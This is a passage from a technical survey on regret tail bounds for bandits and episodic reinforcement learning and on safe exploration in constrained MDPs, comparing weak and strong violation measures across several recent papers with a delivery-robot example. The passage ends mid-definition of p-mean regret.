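Fan and Glynn's simulations agree with these exponents. Most of them used two Gaussian arms with a gap of 0.1, which makes bad runs more common than a gap of 0.5 does. Fan and Glynn estimated the probability that KL-UCB spent at least 80% of its rounds on the worse arm, with true variances from 1 to 4 times the assumed one. As T grew, the estimated exponents settled near the predicted values, which range from −1 to −0.25. With correlated rewards, the exponents approached the theoretical limit on how light the tail can be, which suggests that the limit is exact.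 With rewards of 0 or 1 and means of 0.5 and 0.4, the exponent was near the predicted −1.36, so the tail was lighter than 1/x.

### More exploration and its price

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. For Gaussian arms, this means increasing the bonus to √(2(1 + b)(ln t)/n) for some positive b. The tail exponent is then −(1 + b), and expected regret is (1 + b) times as high.

Setting b to 1 in the example raises typical regret over 10,000 rounds from 37 to 74. The probability that UCB tries the better arm only once falls from 1 in a million to about 1 in 26 billion. On Gaussian arms, b must be at least 1 to keep the second moment from growing like a power of T, so preventing that growth at least doubles expected regret.

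No algorithm can avoid this trade-off. Fan and Glynn prove that if the probability of a regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) on every bandit in a class, then expected regret must be at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins bound. An algorithm that pulls bad arms fewer times also gives up on a good arm after fewer bad rewards, which makes that mistake more likely.

The extra exploration also keeps expected regret logarithmic when the true variance is higher than assumed, as long as it is at most 1 + b times the assumed value. In simulations over 7,000 rounds with b set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the tail exponents were close to −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75, respectively.

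The same method worked in simulations with correlated Gaussian rewards, for which no guarantee exists. Fan and Glynn chose b to give an exponent of about −1.1 at each level of correlation, and the simulated tails matched that exponent. For a correlation of 0.45, this required 2.9 times the usual exploration. Choosing b this way requires knowing the correlation or an upper limit on it.

### Exponentially small tails

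Polynomial tails may still be too heavy for a user who wants very large regret to be practically impossible. In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) study what it takes to make the probability of large regret exponentially small. They describe an algorithm by two exponents, α and β. Its expected regret is at most of order T^α on the worst bandit for each T and at most of order T^β on any fixed bandit, with α ≥ 1/2 and β ≤ α. Logarithmic regret corresponds to β = 0.

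They then derive the lightest possible tail for each pair. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the probability of a regret above x is e^(−E), where the exponent E is at most:

| | T known in advance | T unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst bandit | The smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^β | The smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^β |
| Any fixed bandit | T^β | x^β |

The argument for a fixed bandit compares it with a second bandit in which the best arm is the worst. In the second bandit, an agent with expected regret of order T^β pulls this arm only about T^β times. In the first bandit, the arm produces equally bad rewards over that many pulls with probability about e^(−C·T^β), for some constant C, and the agent then neglects its best arm. If β is 0, the number of pulls is of order ln T, and the probability is a power of T again. Simchi-Levi and colleagues had shown earlier that logarithmic regret on every fixed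 bandit always produces a heavy tail, whereas the best worst-case rate, √T, does not.

For the worst bandit, the gap is about x/T, since a smaller gap could not produce a regret of x. The agent can pull a bad arm at most about T^α/gap times without exceeding its expected regret, and each pull provides evidence of order gap². The total evidence is therefore at most about gap × T^α, or x/T^(1−α).

Knowing T helps because the agent can plan its exploration for the whole run from the outset. An agent that doesn't know T must already have low expected regret after the first few thousand rounds, in case the run ends there, so it can make a serious mistake after relatively little exploration. If it has accumulated regret x by about round x/gap, that regret remains however long the run continues. Its exponent therefore contains x in place of the T in the exponent for an agent that knows T.

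For α = β = 1/2 and T = 10,000 rounds, the limit on the probability that regret exceeds 2,000 on a fixed bandit is e^(−100) for an agent that knows T and e^(−45) for one that doesn't. On the worst bandit, the limit is e^(−20) for both. These figures ignore constants, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also give algorithms that reach these limits, up to logarithmic factors. If T is known, they use successive elimination with a confidence width equal to the smaller of two terms, proportional to 1/√n and 1/n. The 1/√n term applies first and controls the tail on fixed bandits, while the 1/n term applies later and controls the worst case. If β is above 0, the algorithm doesn't require the variance of the rewards as an input, because a wrong value changes only the constants.

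Expected regret on easy problems increases much more than under Fan and Glynn's remedy, which multiplies it by a constant. With β = 1/2, expected regret on a fixed bandit is of order √T. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 after a million rounds, compared with about 14 for ln T.

### Tail bounds for episodic reinforcement learning

In an MDP, the agent can also be wrong about where its actions lead. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version of UCB-VI whose bonus contains K^α in place of the usual log K, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. (It is unrelated to the α of Simchi-Levi and colleagues.) The bonus is roughly

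H √((S + K^α)/n),

so the agent keeps exploring heavily even late in a long run.

Their bound on the regret tail has two parts. Constants and logarithms aside, with gap_min again the smallest positive gap:

- For x between H³SA(S + K^α)/gap_min and H^(3/2)·K^((1+α)/2), the probability of a regret above x is at most e^(−x²/(H³K)), which falls like the tail of a normal distribution.
- For larger x, the probability is at most e^(−K^α), whatever x is.

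The first part covers runs in which the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities stay within their error margins. Optimism then works as intended, and the remaining fluctuations behave like a sum of many small random terms. The second part is the probability that some estimate falls outside its margin. The proof does not bound regret in that case, so the bound stops falling as x increases.

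A larger α makes such failures less likely but raises expected regret, which is at most of order H³SA(S + K^α)/gap_min. The table shows the trade-off for a million episodes, leaving out every factor except K.

| α | Expected regret | End of the normal-type part | Bound on the probability beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 4,000 | e^(−16) |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 32,000 | e^(−1,000) |
| 0.8 | 63,000 | 250,000 | e^(−63,000) |

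The algorithm needs to know K. A second version uses the current episode number instead, and its bound for large x is e^(−(x/H)^α). The reason is similar to the one for bandits with an unknown T. The first x/H episodes can add at most x to the regret, so a larger regret requires a failure after that point, when the bonus already contains about (x/H)^α.

Khodadadian and Moharrami prove only upper bounds on the tail. The true probabilities may be much smaller, and the change of shape between the two parts could come from the proof instead of the algorithm.

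### Distributional regret

Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, treat bandits and MDPs together. They define the distributional regret at level δ as the smallest x for which

P(R(K) > x) ≤ δ.

Distributional regret is an upper quantile of regret. The crude bandit learner ends 100 rounds with a regret of 9.9 in 45% of runs and 0.1 in the rest, so its distributional regret is 9.9 for δ below 0.45 and 0.1 for δ of 0.45 or more. Averaging these values over δ between 0 and 1 gives its expected regret, 4.51.

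A distributional regret bound gives, for every δ at once, a level of cumulative regret that a run exceeds with probability at most δ. The usual high-probability bounds hold only for a δ that the designer chooses in advance and builds into the exploration bonus. A bound for every δ also gives a better bound on expected regret. The average of ln(1/δ) over δ from 0 to 1 is 1, so the logarithm disappears, whereas setting δ to 1/K, where K is the number of episodes, would leave a factor of ln K.

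Lee and Oh obtain such bounds with an optimistic algorithm called EQO+, whose bonus after n visits is

min(c₁/n, c₂/√n).

The designer chooses c₁ and c₂, which may increase over time. With only the c₁/n term and a constant c₁, regret on a bandit with A arms, mean rewards between 0 and 1 and reward variance σ² is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

σ²T ln(4/δ)/c₁ + (3/2)c₁A + the sum of the gaps.

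Increasing c₁ reduces the first term, which contains δ, and increases the second, which doesn't. Setting c₁ to σ√(T/A) makes the bound of order

σ√(AT) × log(1/δ),

with the logarithm outside the square root. Expected regret is of order σ√(AT), without any logarithm. Lee and Oh point out that this confirms a conjecture from Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2020 textbook *Bandit Algorithms*. Existing lower bounds match both rates up to constant factors.

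In the Gaussian example with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, c₁ is about 71. The bound is 1,060 for δ = 0.01 and 2,360 for δ = 0.000001, and every further tenfold reduction in δ adds 326. With ordinary UCB, about one run in a million has a regret of nearly 5,000.

A typical run's regret is much lower than the bound. If the averages equal the true means, the agent stops pulling the worse arm once 71/n falls to about 0.5. This takes about 140 pulls and gives a regret of 70, roughly twice UCB's 37. But this regret grows like √T, so after a million rounds it is about 700, compared with 55 for UCB.

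The 1/n bonus is safer because it is so large at first. After one pull it is 71, so the first reward would have to be about 71 standard deviations below the mean to stop the agent from pulling the better arm again during the run. The agent is most likely to abandon the better arm if its rewards average 1 below its mean over about 140 pulls, and the total probability of such failures is below 10^(−30). With a bonus proportional to 1/√n, the most likely cause of failure is a single very low reward.

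Using only the c₂/√n term, by contrast, can match the Lai–Robbins bound, but regret at level δ may then grow slightly faster than 1/δ, in line with Fan and Glynn's tail of 1/x. A larger c₂ can reduce this growth to (1/δ)^(1/p) for any p above 1, but it also multiplies the logarithmic part of the regret by about p. Fan and Glynn's remedy involves the same trade-off, with 1 + b in place of p.

### Upper bounds for MDPs

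For MDPs with finitely many states and the same transitions at every step, Lee and Oh again get different guarantees from different choices of c₁ and c₂. The bounds here omit constants and all logarithmic factors except those in 1/δ, and they assume that no policy's value exceeds H.

With c₁ of order H√(k/(SA)) in episode k and no c₂ term, regret at level δ is at most of order

(H√(SAK) + HS²A) × log(1/δ).

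This matches the best possible worst-case rate in K and increases only slowly as δ shrinks.

Adding a c₂ term of order H√(log k) keeps the worst-case rate for a given δ and makes regret logarithmic in K on a fixed MDP. But it also adds a term to the bound that grows like a power of 1/δ, so the bound again allows a heavy tail. A third option is to let c₁ and c₂ grow like powers of k, as in the bandit algorithms of Simchi-Levi and colleagues. Regret on a fixed MDP is then of order K^β and depends on δ only through a power of log(1/δ).

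Lee and Oh criticise the 2025 bound of Khodadadian and Moharrami as loose. They rewrite it as a bound on regret at level δ, which has a term in 1/gap_min and another of order H²√(HK log(1/δ)). The second term grows with √K even on a fixed MDP, whereas Lee and Oh's own bound for fixed MDPs has no similar term. They also object that the 2025 bound uses the smallest gap for every action and has a factor of H⁶. Whether the H⁶ objection applies depends on the version of the paper. Khodadadian and Moharrami now state H³ for UCB-VI, although their proof sketch still has H⁶. They state H⁶ for a second algorithm, optimistic Q-learning.

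Because the comparison is between two upper bounds, it shows that Lee and Oh have the tighter analysis, but not how the true tails of the two algorithms compare. For bandits, Fan and Glynn, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, and Lee and Oh can all compare their guarantees with lower bounds. Lee and Oh have no such lower bounds for their MDP results, and they leave open whether those results are optimal. They expect the worst-case trade-off controlled by c₁ to be optimal up to logarithmic factors, because some MDPs behave like a bandit with SA arms.

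## Safety constraints and violations that cancel across episodes

The regret measures so far count only lost reward. Many tasks also have costs that should stay low while the agent learns, such as collisions or wear on a robot's parts. Theorists usually model these tasks as constrained MDPs, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. Let C(π) be the expected total cost of an episode under policy π. A policy is safe if C(π) is at most a given limit b, and the agent tries to find the safe policy with the highest value. Researchers track both reward regret and constraint violation, which is the amount by which C(π) exceeds b. The limit applies to an expected value, so a safe policy can still have individual episodes whose total cost exceeds b.

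### Why regret can be negative

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes in each episode. The fast route earns a reward of 1 and has a near-collision with probability 0.6. The slow route earns 0.5 and has a near-collision with probability 0.2. The probability of a near-collision must not exceed 0.4. The best safe policy picks each route with probability 0.5, which gives a near-collision probability of exactly 0.4 and a value of 0.75. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*.

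Per-episode regret is still Δ_k = V⋆ − V(π_k), but V⋆ is now the value of the best safe policy. This regret is 0.25 on the slow route and −0.25 on the fast route. It can be negative because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one.

Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, use a limit on this advantage. For every policy π,

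V(π) − V⋆ ≤ λ⋆ × max(C(π) − b, 0),

where λ⋆ is the rate at which the best achievable value rises as the limit loosens. Raising the robot's limit by 0.01 would let it take the fast route 2.5 percentage points more often and earn 0.0125 more, so λ⋆ is 1.25. The fast route exceeds the limit by 0.2 and earns 0.25 more than the best safe policy, which is exactly the maximum that the inequality allows.

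### Weak and strong regret

Efroni and colleagues define two versions of each total. The weak versions add up signed errors:

weak regret = sum over k of (V⋆ − V(π_k))

weak violation = sum over k of (C(π_k) − b)

The strong versions add up only the positive errors, with [x]₊ standing for the larger of x and 0:

strong regret = sum over k of [V⋆ − V(π_k)]₊

strong violation = sum over k of [C(π_k) − b]₊

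If a problem has several limits, the violation is usually the largest of the separate totals.

Suppose the robot takes the fast route in odd episodes, breaking the limit by 0.2 each time, and the slow route in even episodes, staying 0.2 inside the limit each time.

| After 100 episodes | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward regret | 0 | 12.5 |
| Constraint violation | 0 | 10 |

Both weak totals are perfect, even though half of the episodes are unsafe and the other half earn too little. Efroni and colleagues call this "cancellation of errors". A bound on a strong total also bounds the corresponding weak total, but the reverse is not true.

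A bound of B on strong violation also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes, since at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For B = 10 and ε = 0.2, that is at most 50 episodes, which matches the example.

Whether cancellation matters depends on the kind of harm. The alternating robot averages 40 near-collisions per 100 trips, the same as the best safe policy. If the limit is meant to control total wear or spending, weak violation is a reasonable measure. But if each trip puts different people at risk, those on odd trips face a 0.6 probability of a near-collision, and the safer even trips don't help them. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving overly safely in one episode doesn't make up for a crash in the one before.

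Averages can also hide violations within a single episode's policy. Pandit and colleagues study contextual bandits, where a policy that meets the limit on average over contexts may still break it in some contexts. They therefore also give a version that applies the limit to each context.

Their inequality also connects the totals:

strong regret ≤ weak regret + λ⋆ × strong violation.

For the alternating robot, the right-hand side is 0 + 1.25 × 10 = 12.5, which equals its strong regret. An algorithm with low weak regret and low strong violation therefore also has low strong regret, provided λ⋆ is not large. If the total reward is at most 1 and some policy stays inside the limit by ξ, then λ⋆ is at most 1/ξ.

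### How a price on violations makes policies oscillate

An agent can't plan for a constrained MDP by working backwards from the last step, because the best action in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere. Efroni and colleagues analyse two alternatives.

One method is linear programming, in which the unknowns are the probabilities of visiting each state and taking each action at every step. The agent uses optimistic estimates of reward and cost, so with high probability it never rules out the best safe policy. It may choose unsafe policies while its estimates are poor, but strong regret and strong violation are both of order √K. The disadvantage is that problems with many states require a lot of computation. One version has about S²AH unknowns, which is 4,000 in the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, but 4 billion with 10,000 states.

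The other is primal-dual learning, which most practical algorithms use. It turns the limit into a price λ on each unit of cost. With a fixed price, the problem is an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost. In each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It plays its current policy and updates its estimates of rewards, costs and transitions.
2. It shifts the policy towards actions with a high long-term reward at the current price.
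3. It raises the price if the policy exceeded the limit and lowers it if the policy stayed inside:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(C(π_k) − b)),

where η is a step size and the agent uses its estimate of C(π_k).

Weak violation stays low because the Lagrange multiplier λ accumulates past violations. Each update changes λ by at least η times the signed violation, so if the cost estimates are exact, weak violation over K episodes is at most (λ_{K+1} − λ_1)/η. If λ is bounded and η is of order 1/√K, this bound is of order √K. However, an unsafe episode followed by an equally cautious one returns λ to its earlier value, so λ keeps no record of either.

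Suppose the robot knows every probability and always takes the better route at the current penalty weight λ. The fast route is worth 1 − 0.6λ and the slow one 0.5 − 0.2λ, so the robot takes the fast route until λ passes 1.25. If λ starts at 0 and η is 1, the robot takes the fast route seven times, which raises λ to 1.4. It then alternates between the slow and the fast route forever, as λ moves between 1.4 and 1.2.

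More data would not stop the alternation, because the robot already has complete information. Reducing η to 0.1 doesn't stop it either, and it extends the initial unsafe period to 63 trips. Only the average of the robot's policies approaches the best safe policy.

Practical algorithms change their policies gradually, which makes the oscillations slower. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains them with control theory. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty per unit of cost, rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier falls until the cost is back at the limit, by which time the multiplier is too low and the cost rises above the limit again. On one simulated robot task, the cost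 and the multiplier oscillated in this way throughout training.

Stooke and colleagues made the Lagrange multiplier also respond to the size of the current violation and to how fast the constraint cost was changing. This damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations on that task, but the method has no regret guarantee.

### Damping the oscillation

A simplified model shows why the waves persist. Let x be the current violation and y the amount by which the price exceeds λ⋆. A high price lowers the cost, and a violation raises the price, so in suitable units

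rate of change of x = −y, and rate of change of y = x.

Under these equations, x² + y² never changes, so the pair circles around the solution without approaching it. Regularisation adds a pull towards the centre:

rate of change of x = −y − τx, and rate of change of y = x − τy.

The distance from the centre now shrinks like e^(−τt), where t is time, and the circle becomes an inward spiral.

Müller and colleagues apply this idea to constrained MDPs in two ways. They reward the policy for randomness, with weight τ, which discourages abrupt switches between actions. They also let the price decay a little before each update:

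λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_k + η(C(π_k) − b),

kept between 0 and a maximum λ_max.

Regularisation also changes where the algorithm converges. If the multiplier λ stops changing at a value between its bounds, then C(π) − b = τλ, so the policy exceeds the limit by τλ. For the robot, this excess is about 0.10 with τ = 0.1 and 0.012 with τ = 0.01. A smaller τ gives a more accurate solution but damps the oscillations more slowly.

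Müller and colleagues balance the two effects by setting τ to K^(−1/7), with η proportional to K^(−5/7) and λ_max to K^(1/14). With probability at least 1 − δ, strong regret and strong violation are then each at most a constant times K^0.93. This was the first sublinear bound on both for a computationally efficient primal-dual algorithm, and it resolved a question Efroni and colleagues had left open.

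The rate is slow, however. The exponent is 13/14 before rounding, so the bound on average violation falls like K^(−1/14), and halving it takes 16,384 times as many episodes. After a million episodes, K^(13/14) is about 370,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

Another experiment compared the plain and regularised methods on a randomly generated problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. The reward was chosen to conflict with the safety constraint, because otherwise a policy could easily satisfy both and the plain method would not oscillate. The plain method had lower weak regret. Its weak reward regret could be negative, because its policies were on average unsafe and earned more than the best safe policy. However, the regularised method had lower strong regret, because its oscillations died down while the plain method kept violating the constraint. A larger step size made the plain method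 oscillate faster but did not change the size of its oscillations.

The results are averages over five runs, with the best of six settings for each method. Müller and colleagues chose these settings empirically, since the theoretical ones would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit. The experiment therefore supports the cancellation explanation but doesn't test the K^0.93 rate.

### Shrinking safety margins

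Because regularisation leaves the policy slightly over the limit, Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a cost of at most b − m_k in episode k, where the margin m_k shrinks like k^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. Apart from an initial period, violation in episode k is at most

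[estimation, optimisation and regularisation errors − m_k]₊.

The margin shrinks no faster than the errors and eventually covers them, so violations stop accumulating. Strong violation is then constant in K, up to logarithmic factors. The margin also reduces reward in every episode. Summing k^(−1/6) over K episodes gives the strong regret bound, which is of order K^(5/6). Ignoring constants, this is 100,000 after a million episodes.

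The constant in the violation bound can be very large because the proof allows the maximum violation, H, in every episode of an initial period. This period lasts on the order of (H³C_B)³ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where C_B is another constant that depends on the size of the problem. With ten steps per episode, the factor H⁹ alone is a billion.

FlexDOME kept violations near zero in experiments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, while two earlier primal-dual methods had more. Removing the regularisation brought the oscillations back. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

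Zuo and colleagues list two earlier algorithms that achieve √K for both strong totals without a known safe policy, so neither K^0.93 nor K^(5/6) is the best known rate for strong regret. However, the convergence guarantee for these two algorithms covers only the average of all policies.

### Accuracy of the final policy

Someone who trains an agent and then deploys it needs the last policy to be safe, not the average one. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) bounds how many episodes the agent needs before its last policy is within ε of both the best safe value and the safety limit. In problems with finitely many states, the bound is of order ε^(−6), down from the ε^(−14) implied by the analysis of Müller and colleagues. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 100 trillion episodes to a million.

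The improvement comes mainly from using a larger τ. The earlier proof had one error term of order 1/λ_max and another of order τλ_max. Making both as small as ε requires λ_max of order 1/ε and τ of order ε². Tran and colleagues instead show that the regularised solution exceeds the limit by exactly τ times its Lagrange multiplier, and that this multiplier stays below a constant. They can therefore set τ to order ε, which damps the oscillations much faster.

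Their results also cover some nonlinear problems, as well as very large state spaces if the rewards, costs and transitions are linear in known features. The ε^(−6) rate requires reusing data from all earlier policies, and the bound becomes ε^(−10) with data from only the current policy. Even with reuse, the bound for linear problems contains a factor of H¹⁶, and the best known lower bound is only ε^(−2).

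Tran and colleagues describe their rate as the tightest so far for learning in an unknown constrained MDP. Zuo and colleagues report a last-policy result with zero violation after order ε^(−4) log(1/ε) iterations. Unlike their regret bound, that result has no failure probability, so the two rates may not be directly comparable.

In an experiment with 15,000 policy updates, the regularised method had much smaller oscillations than the plain one. Tran and colleagues plotted single runs because oscillations that peak at different times in different runs can cancel in the average. They then measured the fluctuations within each of 30 runs.

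### Changing conditions and recalculated prices

The reward and cost functions may also change from episode to episode. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) let an opponent choose both functions, as long as they are linear in d known features. The transition probabilities are unknown but fixed. Their algorithm's weak regret and strong violation are both of order √K. The best previous algorithm for a similar problem had order K^(3/4) and allowed violations to cancel.

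To keep safe episodes from cancelling out violations in others, Yu and colleagues add only positive estimated violations to the running total that determines the penalty weight. Staying well within the limit in one episode therefore doesn't reduce the total. A separate term reduces it in every episode so that the penalty weight doesn't grow too large.

The agent must see the complete reward and cost functions after each episode, including for actions it did not take. Regret is measured against the best single policy that meets the cost limit in every episode. If the comparison policy only had to meet the limit in total across episodes, no algorithm could keep both regret and violation sublinear.

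Pandit and colleagues remove the running account. In each round, their algorithm calculates a new price from its current cost estimates. The price is zero if the estimated cost is already within the limit. Otherwise it is the lowest price that brings the estimated cost down to the limit, up to a maximum of 2/ξ. If the cost jumps past the limit at some price, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump. An informed robot would therefore set the price to 1.25 and mix the two routes equally, which is the best safe policy.

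The algorithm is for contextual bandits, so it does not have to learn transition probabilities. Its strong regret and strong violation are both of order √K. In simulations of choosing controllers for a quadrotor and a building, its violation was 6 to 9 times lower than that of methods that keep a running total of violation, and its regret was lower or comparable.

### Four different safety guarantees

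"Safe learning" can refer to any of four guarantees.

Low total violation means that weak violation grows more slowly than K, so the average cost per episode ends up at or below the limit. The alternating robot fully meets this condition.

When strong violation is low, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount tends to zero. But unsafe episodes can keep occurring forever, as the perfect-square learner's errors do.

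**A safe final policy.** The policy in use at the end of training meets the limit, exactly or within ε. This allows any amount of harm during training. For example, a robot could take the fast route throughout a trial of 1,000 trips, accumulating a strong violation of 200, and switch to the best safe policy only afterwards.

Safety in every episode means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays meets the safety limit. When they all do, strong violation is zero and the final policy is safe.

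If a bound on violation applies to each episode and shrinks over time, as the ULI guarantee does for regret, then strong violation is low and the final policy is nearly safe. The proof by Müller and colleagues uses such a bound. It still allows early violations, which they argue are unavoidable without further assumptions. An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't tell that an action is unsafe until it tries it.

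### What a known safe policy makes possible

Safety in every episode becomes achievable if the agent starts with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost c₀ is below b. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use this knowledge in an algorithm called OptPess-LP:

1. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to every cost estimate, so that with high probability no policy is more costly than it appears.
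2. It plays the known policy until that policy's cautious cost estimate falls below (b + c₀)/2, halfway between its true cost and the limit.
3. From then on, it considers every policy whose cautious cost estimate is within the limit, and plays the one with the highest optimistic value.

For example, suppose the robot knows that the slow route is safe but knows nothing about the fast one. After enough slow trips, its cautious estimate of the near-collision probability is 0.3 for the slow route, but it still has to assume 1 for the fast route. If it takes the fast route with probability p, its cautious estimate for a trip is p + 0.3(1 − p), which stays within the limit of 0.4 for p up to 1/7. It can therefore try the fast route on about 14% of trips while keeping its expected cost within the limit. As its estimates improve, p can rise towards 0.5.

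With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never plays an unsafe policy. Weak and strong regret are then the same, because no safe policy earns more than V⋆. Leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K, regret is at most of order

(H³/(b − c₀)) × √(S³AK).

Staying safe slows the agent's learning. Its caution may exclude the best safe policy at first, so it needs larger reward bonuses to keep exploring, and these bonuses grow as the slack b − c₀ shrinks. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 1, the full regret bound falls below the maximum possible regret only after about 100 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

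Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a strictly safe cost level is achievable but not which policy achieves it. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, limits weak violation to a constant that doesn't depend on K, but the alternating robot would also satisfy such a bound. Like FlexDOME, OptPess-PrimalDual uses a shrinking safety margin, but its proof only requires the sum of the margins to offset the sum of the errors.

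A known safe policy also helps with strong regret. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent knows such a policy and its slack. The agent first plays the policy for a fixed number of episodes to improve its estimates, then uses a Lagrange multiplier together with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Strong regret and strong violation are both of order √K, much better than the K^0.93 of the 2024 algorithm, but each policy update requires solving a harder optimisation problem.

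### Comparing the assumptions

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. "Slack exists" means that some policy stays strictly inside the limit, but the agent doesn't have to know which one.

| Source | Main assumptions | Regret | Violation | Guarantee for the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | Finite states, a safe policy exists | Strong, √K | Strong, √K | None |
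| Efroni and colleagues, primal-dual | Finite states, slack exists | Weak, √K | Weak, √K | None |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | Finite states, known strictly safe policy | Strong, √K | Zero in every episode | Safe |
| Müller and colleagues (2023) | Finite states, known strictly safe policy and slack | Strong, √K | Strong, √K | None |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | Finite states, slack exists | Strong, K^0.93 | Strong, K^0.93 | Error tends to zero |
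| Zuo and colleagues | Finite states, slack exists | Strong, K^(5/6) | Strong, nearly constant | Safe |
| Tran and colleagues | Linear or other structured problem, slack exists | No bound on the total | No bound on the total | Within ε after order ε^(−6) episodes |
| Yu and colleagues | Linear problem, changing rewards and costs, full feedback | Weak, √K | Strong, √K | None |
| Pandit and colleagues | Contextual bandit, accurate prediction method, slack exists | Strong, √K | Strong, √K | None |

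The algorithms of Müller and colleagues (2024), Zuo, Tran and Pandit use the size of the slack to set the maximum Lagrange multiplier, so a designer needs at least a lower estimate of the slack, not just the knowledge that it exists. The guarantees also weaken as the slack shrinks. If the slow route's near-collision probability were 0.39 instead of 0.2, the robot's slack ξ would fall from 0.2 to 0.01, and the bound 1/ξ on the multiplier would rise from 5 to 100.

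## Does lower variance across episodes make learning safer?

A limit on expected cost still allows single episodes to go badly wrong, so a designer might try to make learning safer by keeping results steady. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Harm happens in particular episodes, to particular patients or passengers.
2. Severe harm is worse than its share of an average. One serious crash matters more than many scratches with the same total repair bill.
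3. High variance across episodes is a sign that some of them are severe.
4. A safe learner should therefore keep its variance low.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of crashes and medical treatment, though not of wear or spending. But a patient experiences an actual outcome, and the variance of Δ_k compares only the expected results of policies. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of costing 100 in each episode and otherwise costs nothing, so its expected cost is 1. If an agent plays it every time, the variance of expected cost across episodes is 0, the same as for a policy that always costs exactly 1. The variance of the actual costs is 99 for the risky policy and 0 for the steady one, but an observer may need a long record to notice, because there is a 37% chance that the first 100 episodes contain no costly one.

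The second premise depends on how harm grows with regret. If the harm in an episode is the square of its regret, then

average harm = (average regret)² + variance of regret.

Among learners with the same average regret, lower variance then means less harm. Average harm is 0.01 for learner A and 0.1 for learners B and C. This is the best case for the argument that lower variance makes learning safer. But if any regret above 0.05 causes the same injury regardless of its size, learner A injures someone in all 100 episodes and learner B in only ten.

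The third premise is the weakest. A learner that plays the worst policy in every episode has a regret of 1 each time and a variance of 0. Unusually good episodes also increase variance. A policy that loses 2 in 99 out of 100 episodes and gains 98 in the other has an expected loss of 1 and a variance of 99, the same as the risky policy above, but its worst episodes lose 2 instead of 100. Variance doesn't depend on timing either, so it can't distinguish B from C.

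Low variance does limit severe episodes if average regret is low too. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the share of episodes whose regret is at least t above the average is at most

variance / (variance + t²).

With an average regret of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, at most 1.2% of episodes can have a regret of 1. With the same average but no limit on the variance, up to 10% could.

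Reducing average regret to near 0 also makes the variance small, but the reverse isn't true. When regret lies between 0 and 1 and averages m, its variance is at most m(1 − m), so a learner with an average regret of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01. Penalising variance directly may even discourage learning, because learner B could have kept its variance at 0 by never improving after its ten bad episodes. Lower variance therefore indicates safer learning only among learners with about the same average regret, and only if harm grows faster than regret.

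### Four alternatives on one example

Other measures combine the level of regret with its spread, or look only at the bad episodes. To compare them, suppose that four learners each play 100 episodes of a task in which the best policy has value 1:

- A plays a policy of value 0.9 in every episode, as before.
- D plays a policy of value 0.5 in every episode.
- E plays a policy of value 0.5 in 80 episodes and an optimal policy in the other 20.
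- F plays a policy of value 0.1 in ten episodes and an optimal policy in the other 90.

Mean–variance adds a penalty for spread to the average regret m:

m + ρ × variance of Δ_k,

where the designer chooses the weight ρ. *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives* cites a line of bandit research on risk that includes Sani, Lazaric and Munos's *Risk-aversion in multi-armed bandits* (2012) and several later papers on mean–variance.

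Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average regret in the worst share τ of episodes. It also equals the lowest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (1/(τK)) × sum over k of [Δ_k − t]₊,

where [x]₊ is again the larger of x and 0. The best threshold is the regret at the edge of the worst share.

Worst-episode regret is simply the largest Δ_k.

The p-mean regret comes from Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, who adapted it from the theory of social welfare. For a fixed sequence of policies it is

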